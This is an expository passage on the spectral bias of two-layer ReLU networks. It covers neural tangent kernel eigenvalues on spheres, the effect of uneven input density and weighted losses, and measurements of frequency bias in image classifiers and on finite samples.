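The network is again a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, but gradient descent now trains both layers. The inputs have length 1 and spread evenly over the sphere in d dimensions. For two inputs at an angle θ, with inner product t = cos θ, the kernel is the sum of the kernels for the hidden and the output weights:

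κ(t) = t(π − θ)/(2π) + (sin θ + (π − θ)t)/(2π).

### Why every harmonic is an eigenfunction

On the circle, the waves are eigenfunctions because the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs. For the same reason, the spherical harmonics are eigenfunctions on any sphere.

1. Group the points y of the sphere by their inner product t with x. The points with the same t form a smaller sphere around x, and the kernel has the same value κ(t) at all of them.
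2. Average Y over each of these smaller spheres, which amounts to averaging over all rotations that leave x in place. A rotated harmonic of degree k is again a harmonic of degree k, so the average is one too, and it depends only on t.
3. Up to a constant factor, only one harmonic of degree k depends on t alone. It is the Legendre polynomial Pₖ(t) for dimension d, scaled so that Pₖ(1) = 1. At t = 1 the smaller sphere shrinks to the point x, so the average of Y must be Y(x)Pₖ(t).
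4. The averaging operator multiplies this by κ(t) and averages over t. The factor Y(x) does not depend on t, so the result is Y(x) times a number that depends only on the degree.

The result is the Funk–Hecke formula. The average of κ(x·y)Y(y) over all inputs y equals μₖY(x), where

μₖ = c ∫ κ(t) Pₖ(t) (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2) dt, from −1 to 1.

The factor (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2) is proportional to the probability density of the inner product t between x and a random input, and the constant c makes the density integrate to 1. The first polynomials are P₀ = 1, P₁ = t and P₂ = (dt² − 1)/(d − 1). For d = 2, Pₖ(cos θ) is cos kθ, and the formula becomes the integral used for the circle. *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime* (2020) also uses the formula to show that all harmonics of the same degree share an eigenvalue.

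To count the harmonics, start with the polynomials in d variables whose terms all have degree k. They have one coefficient for each possible term. Laplace's equation imposes one condition for each possible term of degree k − 2, which leaves

N(d, k) = C(d + k − 1, k) − C(d + k − 3, k − 2)

independent harmonics, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. This gives 2 harmonics per frequency on the circle and 2k + 1 on the ordinary sphere in three dimensions. If d is much larger than k, it is close to dᵏ/k!.

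The eigenvalues, counted once for each harmonic, sum to the kernel's value for two equal inputs, κ(1) = 1.

### Fixed dimension: eigenvalues fall as k^(−d)

In *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, Alberto Bietti and Julien Mairal showed that, for fixed d, the eigenvalues of even degree k approach a constant times k^(−d) as k grows. The odd degrees from 3 on have eigenvalue zero, as on the circle. If gradient descent trains only the output weights, the eigenvalues fall faster, as k^(−d−2). For d = 2, these rates are the k^(−2) and k^(−4) found on the circle. In three dimensions, doubling a high degree multiplies the training time by about 8, and going from degree 4 to degree 8 multiplies it by 9.

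Bietti and Mairal also used the decay to find out which targets suit the kernel. They measure a target by its norm, whose square is the sum of its squared coefficients, each divided by the eigenvalue of its harmonic, so a target with much weight on small eigenvalues has a large norm. An even function has a finite norm if it has at least d/2 bounded derivatives, compared with d/2 + 1 if only the output weights are trained. For an even function whose slope is bounded, they also bound the error of the best approximation with norm at most δ. Up to a logarithmic factor, this bound falls as δ^(−1/(d/2−1)), so in 100 dimensions, halving the bound requires a δ 2⁴⁹ times as large. A drawback of the larger function space is that it includes functions of norm 1 that are arbitrarily steep in places.

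### High dimension: one factor of d per degree

The power law k^(−d) sets in only when the degree is much larger than the dimension. Inputs with a hundred coordinates call for the opposite limit, in which k stays fixed and d grows. Here the power series of the kernel gives the answer:

κ(t) = 1/(2π) + t/2 + 3t²/(4π) + 5t⁴/(48π) + …

Two random inputs in high dimension are nearly perpendicular, and tᵏ is then almost a pure harmonic of degree k. The harmonics of degree k therefore split the k-th coefficient aₖ of the series almost equally among themselves:

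μₖ ≈ aₖ / N(d, k) ≈ k! aₖ / dᵏ.

Each extra degree lowers the eigenvalue by about a factor of d. Greg Yang and Hadi Salman's *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) states a general limit in which the top eigenvalues approach the derivatives of the kernel function. The eigenvalues here agree with that limit, since k! aₖ is the k-th derivative of κ at zero.

The Funk–Hecke integral gives the exact values. Odd degrees from 3 on are zero in every column.

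| Degree | d = 3 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.184 | 0.162 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.039 | 0.0043 | 0.000047 |
| 4 | 0.0026 | 0.000048 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 6 | 0.00070 | 0.0000031 | 8.7 × 10⁻¹² |

Bietti and Mairal use a kernel twice as large as the one here, so their eigenvalues are also twice as large. The Gaussian inputs in the earlier sections had a typical length of √d instead of 1, which made the eigenvalues d times larger but didn't change their order.

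Training the hidden weights along with the output weights increases the eigenvalues of higher degrees by larger factors. In high dimension it multiplies the eigenvalue of degree k by about k + 1, which is a factor of 3 for degree 2 and 5 for degree 4. These factors are small compared with the factor of d that separates the eigenvalues of neighbouring degrees.

### Training time in 100 dimensions

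With 100 inputs, the largest eigenvalue is 0.162, so training is stable for step sizes up to about 12. The table shows the time constants for the step size of 0.1 used in the earlier examples and for a step size of 10, which is close to the limit.

| Degree | Number of harmonics | Share of the trace | Steps, step size 0.1 | Steps, step size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16.2% | 31 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 1,000 | 10 |
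| 2 | 5,049 | 23.8% | 106,000 | 1,060 |
| 4 | 4,416,225 | 3.3% | 665 million | 6.6 million |
| 6 | 1.6 billion | 1.4% | 570 billion | 5.7 billion |

A network trained for 10,000 steps at the larger step size fits the constant, linear and quadratic parts of the target almost perfectly and leaves more than 99% of the degree-4 error. The loss curve is then flat for millions of steps. The plateau is this long even if the target contains only a single harmonic of degree 4, because the time needed to fit the degree-4 part depends on its eigenvalue and not on how many harmonics the target contains.

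A general target also needs data in proportion to the number of harmonics, because n examples can determine at most n independent coefficients. Reducing the squared error of a general degree-4 target to 1% would take about 31 million steps on at least 4.4 million examples, or more than 10¹⁴ gradient computations. For degree 6, the same reduction would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ gradient computations on a network with at least 1.6 billion weights. In 10 dimensions, the time constant of degree 4 is only about 1,000 steps at a step size of 10.

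### A guarantee for the leading eigenfunctions

The time constants apply to an infinitely wide network with unlimited data. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a version of this result for finite networks and samples. It covers a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained and inputs drawn from any distribution on the sphere.

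Order the eigenfunctions with positive eigenvalues from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and take the first r of them, where the cut must not separate functions with equal eigenvalues. Let V be the matrix whose i-th column lists the values of eigenfunction i at the n training inputs, divided by √n. If y is the list of targets and ŷ the list of outputs after T steps, Vᵀ(y − ŷ) contains the components of the residual along the leading eigenfunctions. With high probability,

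‖Vᵀ(y − ŷ)‖/√n ≤ 2(1 − λᵣ)ᵀ ‖Vᵀy‖/√n + ε,

where the superscript T on (1 − λᵣ) is the number of steps, λᵣ is the smallest of the r eigenvalues and ε is an error of one's choice. Apart from logarithmic factors, the conditions are as follows.

- The targets lie between −1 and 1, and the r eigenfunctions never exceed some number M in absolute value.
- The number of examples is at least 1/ε² times the larger of 1/(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁)² and M⁴r².
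- The width is at least a polynomial in T, 1/λᵣ and 1/ε.
- A small factor, proportional to ε, multiplies the network's output so that the untrained network hardly contributes, and the step size is matched to the width and this factor.

The theorem doesn't restrict the target in any other way, so the target may contain components that the network never learns. The required width depends on λᵣ, whereas in the theorem of Arora and colleagues it depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the whole kernel matrix. The guarantee for the low degrees can therefore hold even when the network is too narrow to fit all its training data. The bound uses the slowest rate among the r components for all of them, but applying it to a smaller group gives a faster rate for the first few.

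The proof starts from the kernel-regime update of the residual, which holds up to a small error as long as the weights stay close to their starting values. Cao and colleagues show by induction that they do if the network is wide enough. They then project the residual onto the leading eigenvectors of the kernel matrix on the sample and replace these eigenvectors with the eigenfunctions. The replacement needs a gap between λᵣ and λᵣ₊₁, because a finite sample can mix their eigenfunctions if the two eigenvalues are too close.

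The theorem requires far more examples and units than are needed in practice. For 10 inputs and degrees up to 2, r is 65 and M² can be as large as 54, so the theorem requires about 12 million/ε² examples. The width in the proof grows as λᵣ^(−14), which gives more than 10³¹ units even if every other factor is 1. The paper's experiments used 1,000 examples and 4,096 units.

### The lower bound and the odd degrees

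Cao and colleagues also give a lower bound on the eigenvalues for evenly spread inputs. In their theorem, the eigenvalues of even degrees k ≥ 2 are at least of order k^(−d) or d^(1−k), whichever is larger, and those of odd degrees k ≥ 3 are zero. Their list of contributions wrongly applies the bound to every degree k ≥ 0, and the version published in 2021 has the same mismatch. Their experiments leave odd degrees above 1 out of the targets because those eigenvalues are zero.

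Two corollaries repeat the error. They guarantee convergence for all harmonics below a given degree, including those of odd degree, but they can hold only for the constant, linear and even-degree harmonics.

A second problem with the bound for high dimension is that its eigenvalue order, d^(1−k), is one power of d too large. The correct order is d^(−k), as in the table. There are about d²/2 harmonics of degree 2, so if each had an eigenvalue of order 1/d, their sum would grow in proportion to d. But the sum cannot exceed the kernel's value for two equal inputs, which is 1.5 in the paper's scaling. The same check rules out the paper's claim that the eigenvalue of degree 1 stays of order 1 as d grows. For the kernel of the output weights, *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) finds that only the constant has an eigenvalue of order 1, and that the squares of all the others add up to about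 1/d. The extra power of d arises because the proof squares a factor of (d − 1)/(2π) where the Funk–Hecke formula has the ratio of the surface areas of two spheres, which grows only as √d. Low degrees are still fitted first, but in 100 dimensions each degree above 0 takes about a hundred times longer than the published bound suggests.

Bias terms restore the odd degrees, as they do on the circle. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, calculated the power-series coefficients of the tangent kernel for bias terms that start at zero and enter each unit with a factor β. For a two-layer network and high powers of t, the odd coefficients are β² times as large as the neighbouring even ones, so they vanish without bias terms. Each odd power contributes a positive amount to the harmonics of its own degree and of the lower odd degrees, so every odd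 degree has a positive eigenvalue. By the same formula, a second hidden layer without bias terms makes the odd coefficients 5/7 as large as the even ones.

Chen and Xu also proved that with bias terms, the tangent kernels of all depths have the same function space as the Laplace kernel e^(−c‖x−y‖). The eigenvalues at different depths therefore differ only by bounded factors, and they fall as k^(−d) at every depth.

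### Experiments on sums of harmonics

In 2019, Cao and colleagues trained both layers of a network with 4,096 hidden units on 1,000 inputs in 10 dimensions, using plain gradient descent. The target was a sum of three harmonics of degrees 1, 2 and 4, each depending on the input's component along its own random direction. The part of the residual along the degree-1 harmonic vanished first, then the degree-2 part, then the degree-4 part. The order was the same when the harmonics had amplitudes of 1, 3 and 5. On a logarithmic scale, the residual curves were close to straight lines, as the mode-by-mode formula predicts.

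The experiment confirms the order and the exponential shape but is a weaker test of the eigenvalues. For the starting weights used, the kernel's eigenvalues are 0.075 for degree 1, 0.0057 for degree 2 and 0.000056 for degree 4. The degree-2 part should therefore take 13 times as long as the linear part, and the degree-4 part 100 times as long as the degree-2 part. A sample of 1,000 inputs is too small to test the factor of 100 cleanly, since there are already 725 harmonics of degrees 0, 1, 2 and 4.

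Cao and colleagues also tried targets with components of many degrees, such as cos 4s + cos 6s and 10(s² + s⁴ + s¹⁰), where s is the input's component along a fixed direction. The low-degree components of the error again shrank faster, but some components grew for a while early in training. The researchers attribute this growth to the influence of components they did not track.

In the last set of runs, the inputs did not spread evenly over the sphere:

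- One half of the sphere received three quarters of the inputs and the other half one quarter.
- The inputs came from a Gaussian distribution with a nonzero mean and unequal spread in different directions, and the researchers then scaled them to length 1.
- The inputs came from a mixture of three such Gaussians.

Harmonics are no longer exact eigenfunctions for such data, so the parts of the residual can mix. The low-degree parts still shrank faster in all three cases, and Cao and colleagues conclude that the theory is robust to some mismatch in the input distribution. But all three distributions still cover the whole sphere, so the result does not extend to data confined to a small part of it.

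### Random-feature results from 2026

The order of the degrees also determines when to stop training. Deborah Oliveira and Elliot Paquette, in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, use this order to explain weak-to-strong generalization, in which a large model outperforms the smaller model that supplies its labels. The teacher is a random-feature network with m hidden units whose output weights fit the true target as well as possible. The student is an infinitely wide random-feature network trained only on the teacher's outputs, with early stopping.

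They estimate that the time the student needs to learn a target of degree k is 1 over the eigenvalue of that degree. This time is of order d^(k+1) in their scaling, where the hidden weights have length 1. It is of order d^k if the units receive inputs of order 1, as in a network with Gaussian hidden weights.

Let m = d^α and let the target be a single harmonic of degree k < α. The teacher's error is then of order d^(k−α), mostly in harmonics of degree close to α. The student learns degree k long before these, so if training stops in between, the student fits the target but reproduces little of the teacher's error. The student's error is then of the order of the teacher's error squared. With m = d³ and k = 2, for example, the teacher's error is of order 1/d and the student's is of order 1/d². Oliveira and Paquette also show that no stopping time can bring the student's error below the square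 of the teacher's. They prove these results for formulas that approximate the two errors. For the ReLU network itself, the results depend on the assumption that its random features behave like Gaussian ones. Their simulations with d = 8, 16 and 28 agree closely with the formulas.

Targets with several degrees are harder because the best stopping time differs between degrees. In one example, the target is a harmonic of degree 2 plus one of degree 4, whose share of the target's mean square is proportional to d^(−5), and the teacher has d⁵ units. By the time the student has learned the degree-4 part, it has also fit the teacher's degree-4 errors. The student's best error is of order d^(−5) and the teacher's is of order d^(−3), so the student does not reach the square of the teacher's error, d^(−6). If the teacher has only d³ units and the degree-4 share is proportional to 1/d, the teacher cannot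 represent the degree-4 part. The student then improves on the teacher by at most a constant factor, no matter when training stops.

*Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (2026) calculates the spectrum for random features with bias terms. Every harmonic is again an eigenfunction, and the eigenvalues fall as k^(−d−2). Bietti and Mairal give the same power for output weights without bias terms, but with bias terms it also holds for odd degrees.

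The decay k^(−d−2) also matters when the hidden weights move far from their starting values. *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies* (Chizat, Colombo and colleagues, 2026) studies an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network in which both layers move freely. It represents the network as a distribution of units over directions on the sphere, and training changes this distribution. Its main tool is a simpler model on a torus (a box whose opposite sides are joined), with a kernel whose eigenvalues fall as k^(−2s). In this model, when the distribution is close to a uniform target, an error of frequency k shrinks at a rate proportional to k^(2−2s). The ReLU network corresponds to s = (d + 2)/2, which gives a rate proportional to k^(−d), the same power as for the tangent kernel with both layers trained. Since the rates approach zero as k grows, no single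 exponential rate covers all frequencies, and the total error falls only as a power of time. The paper proves such a power law for the ReLU network, provided that training starts close enough to the target.

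## Inputs spread unevenly

Sines, cosines and spherical harmonics are eigenfunctions only if the inputs cover the circle or the sphere evenly. Belis and colleagues therefore limit the Fourier explanation of spectral bias to evenly spread data and kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs. Real data are clustered. For example, photographs of cats resemble one another more than they resemble photographs of ships, and most arrangements of pixels never occur as photographs.

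### Why the eigenfunctions depend on the data

The kernel's averaging operator counts every input once, so a region with many inputs has a large say in the result.

When inputs spread evenly on the circle, the constant function 1 is an eigenfunction of the kernel operator for trained hidden weights and bias terms, because the operator maps it to 0.176 at every point. If one half of the circle holds three quarters of the inputs, the operator instead gives 0.247 in the middle of the dense half and 0.105 in the middle of the sparse half. These values differ, so the constant is no longer an eigenfunction, even though the network is the same. During training, each example in the dense half also corrects the output at its many neighbours, and these corrections add up.

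### A circle with dense and sparse regions

In *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020), Ronen Basri, Meirav Galun and colleagues found the kernel's eigenfunctions for inputs on a circle divided into regions, each with constant density. The density p(x) is the share of inputs per radian, so p = 1/(2π) ≈ 0.159 everywhere when the inputs are spread evenly. Gradient descent trains the hidden weights and biases of a two-layer network, so the kernel is again h(θ) = (1 + cos θ)(π − θ)/(4π).

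A short calculation leads to their main result.

1. An eigenfunction u with eigenvalue λ satisfies λu(x) = ∫ h(x − z) p(z) u(z) dz, where the integral runs over the circle.
2. Differentiate both sides twice with respect to x. The kernel has a corner at zero angle, where its slope drops by 1/π, and this corner contributes −p(x)u(x)/π. The smooth rest of the kernel contributes an average over the circle, which is small if u oscillates fast.
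3. This leaves u'' ≈ −(p/(πλ)) u. Wherever p is constant, u is therefore a sine wave of frequency √(p/(πλ)).

A single eigenfunction thus oscillates faster where the inputs are denser, with a local frequency proportional to the square root of the density. Basri, Galun and colleagues reach the same equation by taking six derivatives. Their proof assumes that after half a turn the density repeats and u changes sign, and they argue that one can remap other data to fit the first assumption. On an evenly covered circle, the equation gives λ = 1/(2π²k²) for frequency k. This is exact for odd frequencies from 3 on, but 3% too low for frequency 10 and less than half the true value for frequency 2.

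The paper's main example divides the circle into three equal parts with densities in the ratio 1:2:4. The table describes an eigenfunction that completes 10 cycles around the whole circle. It also gives the time constant, at a step size of 0.1, for a wave of frequency 10 in each part.

| Part of the circle | Share of the inputs | Local frequency of the eigenfunction | Time constant for frequency 10 |
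|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 14% | 6.8 | 23,000 steps |
| Middle | 29% | 9.6 | 11,500 steps |
| Dense | 57% | 13.6 | 5,800 steps |

The eigenfunction and its slope must be continuous where two parts meet, so its amplitude in the sparser part is between 1 and the square root of the density ratio times its amplitude in the denser part.

The researchers computed the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix numerically for this example and measured their frequency in each part. The measurements closely matched the formula for both the two-layer kernel and the kernel of a depth-10 network. The researchers also tried a density that varies smoothly by a factor of 5 around the circle, a case the proof does not cover. The eigenvectors again oscillated faster where there were more inputs, and their frequency changed gradually.

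### Training time depends on frequency and density

If the target is cos kx, then in a region with density p it resembles the eigenfunction whose local frequency there is k. That eigenfunction's eigenvalue satisfies k² = p/(πλ), so λ = p/(πk²) and the time constant is πk²/(2ηp). The time constant grows as k², as it does on an evenly covered circle, and doubling the density halves it.

The sparsest region converges last. Basri, Galun and colleagues proved that gradient descent fits cos kx on the whole circle to a given accuracy in at most a number of steps proportional to k²/p\*, up to logarithmic factors, where p\* is the lowest density. The target also has components along eigenfunctions with still smaller eigenvalues, because k may fall between the local frequencies of two eigenfunctions and because eigenfunctions that are orthogonal over the whole circle are not orthogonal over one region.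 The proof shows that these components are small.

A 2020 experiment tested the rule that learning speed is proportional to the density of the inputs. It trained a two-layer network with 4,000 hidden units on 734 points from a circle divided into three parts, with densities in the ratio 1:2:4. In each part, the training time grew as k², where k is the frequency of the target function. The median ratios between the learning speeds in the three parts were 1:1.96:3.89, close to the predicted 1:2:4.

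For inputs on a sphere in d dimensions, the researchers conjecture that training time grows as k^d/p\*. The paper's abstract states this without restriction, but the proof covers only the circle. For d = 3, they trained networks with 8,000 hidden units on a sphere whose two halves had different densities, and training times grew roughly as k³. But with density ratios of 2, 3 and 4, the denser half converged only 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99 times as fast. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the small samples, which had 300 points in the sparse half.

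### When a high frequency comes before a low one

In the best-known experiment in the 2020 paper, the target was 0.4 cos 16x + cos x, the sum of a fast wave and a slow one. The 10,000 inputs lay on a circle, with 40 times as many in one half as in the other. The network took 40 epochs to fit the slow wave well in the sparse half. By then, it had already fitted most of the fast wave in the dense half.

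This network had ten layers of 256 units, so the result does not carry over directly to two layers. By the rule k²/p, frequency 16 in the dense half should take 16²/40 = 6.4 times as long as frequency 1 in the sparse half. The rule is rough at frequency 1, but it suggests that a two-layer network in the kernel regime would still fit the slow wave first unless the density ratio exceeded about 256. Depth probably explains much of the difference. The same paper computed tangent kernels for up to 50 layers and found that the eigenvalues of deeper networks fall more slowly at low frequencies, so these networks learn frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5. With a smaller gap in learning speed between slow and fast waves, a density ratio of 40 can be enough to reverse the order.

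Gradient descent therefore fits low frequencies first among regions of equal density, but between regions of different density the order depends on both frequency and density. On the circle, the network can learn waves of √r times the frequency in the same time in a region with r times the density. If the conjecture for the sphere is right, this factor is only the d-th root of r, but densities can also differ far more in high dimensions.

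Gradient descent fits a given frequency faster where inputs are denser, so early stopping protects less well against high-frequency noise. The network may fit the noise in dense regions before it learns a smooth target in sparse ones.

### Weighting the points restores the even-density order

Eigenfunctions for a general density in high dimension are hard to calculate. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (Yu, Yang and Townsend, 2022) avoids the problem by changing the loss. It multiplies the squared residual at each input xᵢ by a weight cᵢ, giving the loss ½ Σᵢ cᵢ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))². The weights come from numerical integration, which approximates the integral of a function by a weighted sum of its values at given points. If the n inputs are a random sample with density p, a reasonable choice is cᵢ = 1/(n p(xᵢ)).

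These weights cancel the density in the averaging operator, so it averages evenly over the sphere however the inputs are distributed. Its eigenfunctions are therefore again the spherical harmonics, up to numerical integration error. The network is a two-layer ReLU network with bias terms and fixed output weights.

For a target without harmonics above some degree L, Yu and colleagues proved that with high probability the degree-k part of the residual is multiplied by 1 − 2ημₖ at each step, where μₖ is proportional to the eigenvalue for evenly spread inputs. The formula holds up to three errors. One is small for a wide enough network with small enough starting weights. The other two come from the numerical integration and vanish as the number of inputs grows, provided that the integration weights integrate smooth functions increasingly accurately. The bound on one of these two divides the integration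 error for each degree by μₖ, so high degrees require very accurate integration weights.

The theorem assumes that accurate weights exist for the given inputs. Without them, the researchers argue, the training values contain too little information about the target's frequencies for the question to make sense. Data confined to a small part of the sphere would not meet this condition, because no weights can make up for regions without inputs.

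A 2022 experiment used 1,140 points on the circle, with about 90% of them in an arc covering a fifth of it. The arc was about 50 times as dense as the emptiest part of the circle. The target was the sum of sin kφ for k from 1 to 9, and the network had 50,000 hidden units. The network learned the frequencies in a clearer order from low to high with the weighted loss than with the ordinary loss. This agrees with the rule that learning time under the ordinary loss scales as k²/p, where p is the local density of the data. Under that rule, frequency 9 in the dense arc takes only about 1.6 times as long as frequency 1 in the emptiest part. When the network was trained on one wave at a time with the weighted loss, the number of steps grew as k², as it does on evenly spread data.

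### A loss that reverses the order

One can also choose weights to change the order in which harmonics are fitted. Yu and colleagues split the residual into its harmonics and multiply the squared degree-k part by (1 + k)^(2s), where s is adjustable. The loss is then the square of a Sobolev norm, which counts fast variation more heavily than slow variation when s > 0. Each step now multiplies the degree-k part of the residual by 1 − 2ημₖ(1 + k)^(2s). Since μₖ falls as k^(−d), the weight cancels this decay at high degrees if s = d/2, which is 1 on the circle.

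The balance point differs at low frequencies. The table compares frequencies 1 and 9 on the circle, using the eigenvalues for evenly spread inputs.

| s | Rate for frequency 1 divided by rate for frequency 9 |
|---|---|
| −1 | 4,500 |
| 0 (ordinary weighted loss) | 181 |
| 1 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 0.29 |

The two rates are equal at about s = 1.6. The experiment on the 1,140 points followed this pattern. The higher frequencies caught up as s increased, and the order was fully reversed for s above 2. The order also reversed at s = 2.5 on the ordinary sphere, with 2,500 points and a target made of harmonics of even degree up to 30.

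A ReLU network's output has corners, which contain waves of every frequency. For s of 1.5 or more, the corners make the full Sobolev norm infinite unless the network computes a linear function plus a constant. The researchers therefore sum only up to a maximum frequency, which is 30 on the circle. A negative s slows the fitting of high frequencies further, which helps if the noise is high-frequency.

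### Measuring frequency in image classifiers

None of these calculations describes a network trained on photographs. Computing the Fourier transform of such a network's function would require samples throughout a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) measured frequency in two indirect ways on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

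The first method adds a wave to the training labels, as Rahaman and colleagues had done for two classes of digits. The wave depends on the length of the image, treated as a vector of pixel values. Where the wave is high, some of the label's probability moves from the correct class to all classes equally. Comparing the network's loss on held-out images with clean labels and with wavy labels shows when the network begins to reproduce the wave. On CIFAR-10, networks learned waves of low enough frequency almost immediately, but did not learn waves of high enough frequency within 250 epochs. Wider networks learned a given frequency more readily.

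The second method blends one held-out image into another in 50 to 100 steps and records the predicted class probabilities at each step. A Fourier transform of these probabilities along the path gives the share of high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the researchers averaged over 200 pairs of images from each class and 200 pairs from each combination of two classes.

During training on CIFAR-10, the share of high frequencies rose on paths between different classes and fell on paths within a class. More accurate networks had a larger gap between the two, whether the accuracy came from a better architecture, longer training, more data, altered copies of the images or training on another network's predictions. On ImageNet the gap also widened during training, but the share within classes rose for some networks and fell for others. The share within a class was higher when its images were more varied.

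The first finding agrees with spectral bias as the kernel describes it. The fall within classes does not follow from the mode-by-mode formula, in which rapidly varying modes are fitted last. It may partly come from the method, because as a classifier becomes more confident, its probabilities stay close to 0 or 1 within a class and change abruptly at the boundary, even if the underlying outputs vary smoothly.

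These networks also differed from the two-layer network in the theory. They were deep, mostly convolutional (they apply the same small filters across the whole image), trained with cross-entropy, and not constrained to the kernel regime. The measurements show that large classifiers also learn low frequencies first, but they do not test the eigenvalues or the rule k²/p.

### Frequency of the function and frequency in the image

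In another experiment, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues varied the label wave along one direction in image space at a time. Each direction was a coarse or fine striped pattern, and the networks learned the wave most easily along the coarse ones. The researchers connect this with the work on uneven density, since natural images contain much more coarse variation than fine variation. They also consider two other explanations, the small size of the fine components and the convolutional architecture, but they don't determine the cause.

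The frequency of a function differs from the frequency of patterns in an image. For example, the difference between two neighbouring pixels depends entirely on fine image detail, but it is a linear function of the input, so it is as smooth as a non-constant function can be. Several recent measurements concern image frequency only. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) defines a classifier's simplicity bias as the share of its sensitivity that falls on coarse image components. *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (2026) tracks image generators during training and finds about 20% too much coarse and medium structure. By the end of training, the amount of coarse structure is right, but some fine structure is still missing.

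### Kernel eigenfunctions on real images

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) tested the theory directly on photographs in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*. They propose a formula for the eigenfunctions and eigenvalues of any kernel that does not change when all inputs are rotated together, such as the tangent kernel of an ordinary dense ReLU network. The formula needs only the data's covariance matrix, which lists how strongly each pair of input coordinates varies together.

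The eigenvectors of this matrix are the principal directions of the data, and its eigenvalues γ₁, γ₂, … are the variances along them. Let zᵢ be the input's coordinate along direction i, scaled to variance 1. The proposed eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials in the zᵢ, which are the polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another when z is Gaussian. The first ones are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. A product of total degree k has the eigenvalue

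λ = cₖ × (one factor γᵢ for each power of zᵢ),

where cₖ is k! times the k-th coefficient in the kernel's power series. If the variance is the same in all d directions and adds up to 1, every γᵢ is 1/d and the formula gives k! aₖ/dᵏ, the result for the high-dimensional sphere.

If the variances differ between directions, a function's degree alone no longer determines when the network learns it. With both layers trained and inputs of length about 1, the kernel has c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 0.477. If the first direction holds a tenth of the total variance, the quadratic function of z₁ has an eigenvalue of 0.477 × 0.1² = 0.0048. A linear function along a direction with less than about 1% of the variance has a smaller eigenvalue, so the network learns it after the quadratic one.

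Karkada and colleagues proved the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. It closely matched the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions they computed numerically on image datasets, including CIFAR-5m (a much larger set of CIFAR-like images) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The formula also predicted how the test error of kernel regression falls as the number of examples grows.

The formula fails if the higher-degree terms of the kernel are too large, and for ReLU tangent kernels it is less accurate if most of the variance lies in a few directions. It also requires data that are roughly Gaussian along each direction, which simple datasets often are not. It matched results on MNIST less closely than on CIFAR-5m, and on tabular data less closely still.

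*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* reaches a related conclusion for very deep networks. Near the start of training, the eigenvectors of their tangent kernel align with the principal patterns of the dataset.

Karkada and colleagues also trained three-layer ReLU networks whose hidden weights moved far from their starting values. Each network learned one Hermite polynomial, on Gaussian data or on CIFAR-5m, and the researchers counted the steps until the error fell to 0.1. The networks learned the polynomials in the predicted order, but training time grew as 1/√λ instead of the kernel regime's 1/λ, so an eigenvalue 100 times smaller made training about 10 times as long.

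## Limited samples and limited width

The rates in the earlier settings assume infinitely many hidden units and, in most cases, infinitely many inputs. With n examples and m units, there are three separate questions: whether gradient descent still fits the modes in order at the training inputs, whether it also does so between them, and how large n and m have to be.

As long as the tangent kernel stays fixed, the order in which gradient descent fits modes at the training inputs follows from the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the n × n kernel matrix K. These depend on which inputs were sampled. K converges to the ideal operator as n grows, as Takeuchi and colleagues note, so the ideal order is informative about a real training run only for the modes on which K is already close to its limit.

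### Sampling changes the small eigenvalues most

For the random-feature network with 10 Gaussian inputs, the ideal eigenvalues are 1.673 (once), 0.25 (10 times), 0.0138 (54 times) and 0.00008 (660 times), followed by smaller ones. Two effects make the eigenvalues of K differ from these.

One effect of limited samples is that functions uncorrelated over the whole distribution are slightly correlated over n random inputs. If N functions share the eigenvalue λ, some combinations of them are by chance large on the sample and others small, so the N eigenvalues spread out. If the functions behaved like independent random numbers, then for large N and n the eigenvalues would lie between λ(1 − √(N/n))² and λ(1 + √(N/n))², by a theorem of Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur.

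The other effect comes from the trace. The eigenvalues of K sum to about 5, as the ideal ones do. In the ideal operator, infinitely many slow functions account for the last 0.080 of this sum. K has only n eigenvalues, so the slow functions add about 0.080/n to each of them. The table combines the two effects.

| Group | Ideal eigenvalue | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (10) | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.43 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
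| Quadratic (54) | 0.0138 | 0.002 to 0.04 | 0.008 to 0.021 |
| Degree 4 (660) | 0.00008 | no separate group | 0.00003 to 0.0003 |

With 1,000 examples, the linear eigenvalues are off by at most a fifth, but the degree-4 eigenvalues, which are equal in the ideal case, differ from one another by a factor of about 10. With 100 examples, K has fewer eigenvalues than there are degree-4 functions, so the full degree-4 group cannot appear in its spectrum.

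Ho and colleagues ran this check for d = 10. The eigenvalues were within about 20% of their theoretical values with 1,000 examples and within about 50% with 100, and their order never reversed. They give one error figure for each sample size, and both fit the linear row of the table better than the quadratic row, where the estimate allows errors of 50% even with 1,000 examples. It is unsurprising that the order held, since even with 100 examples the smallest linear eigenvalue should be about three times the largest quadratic one.

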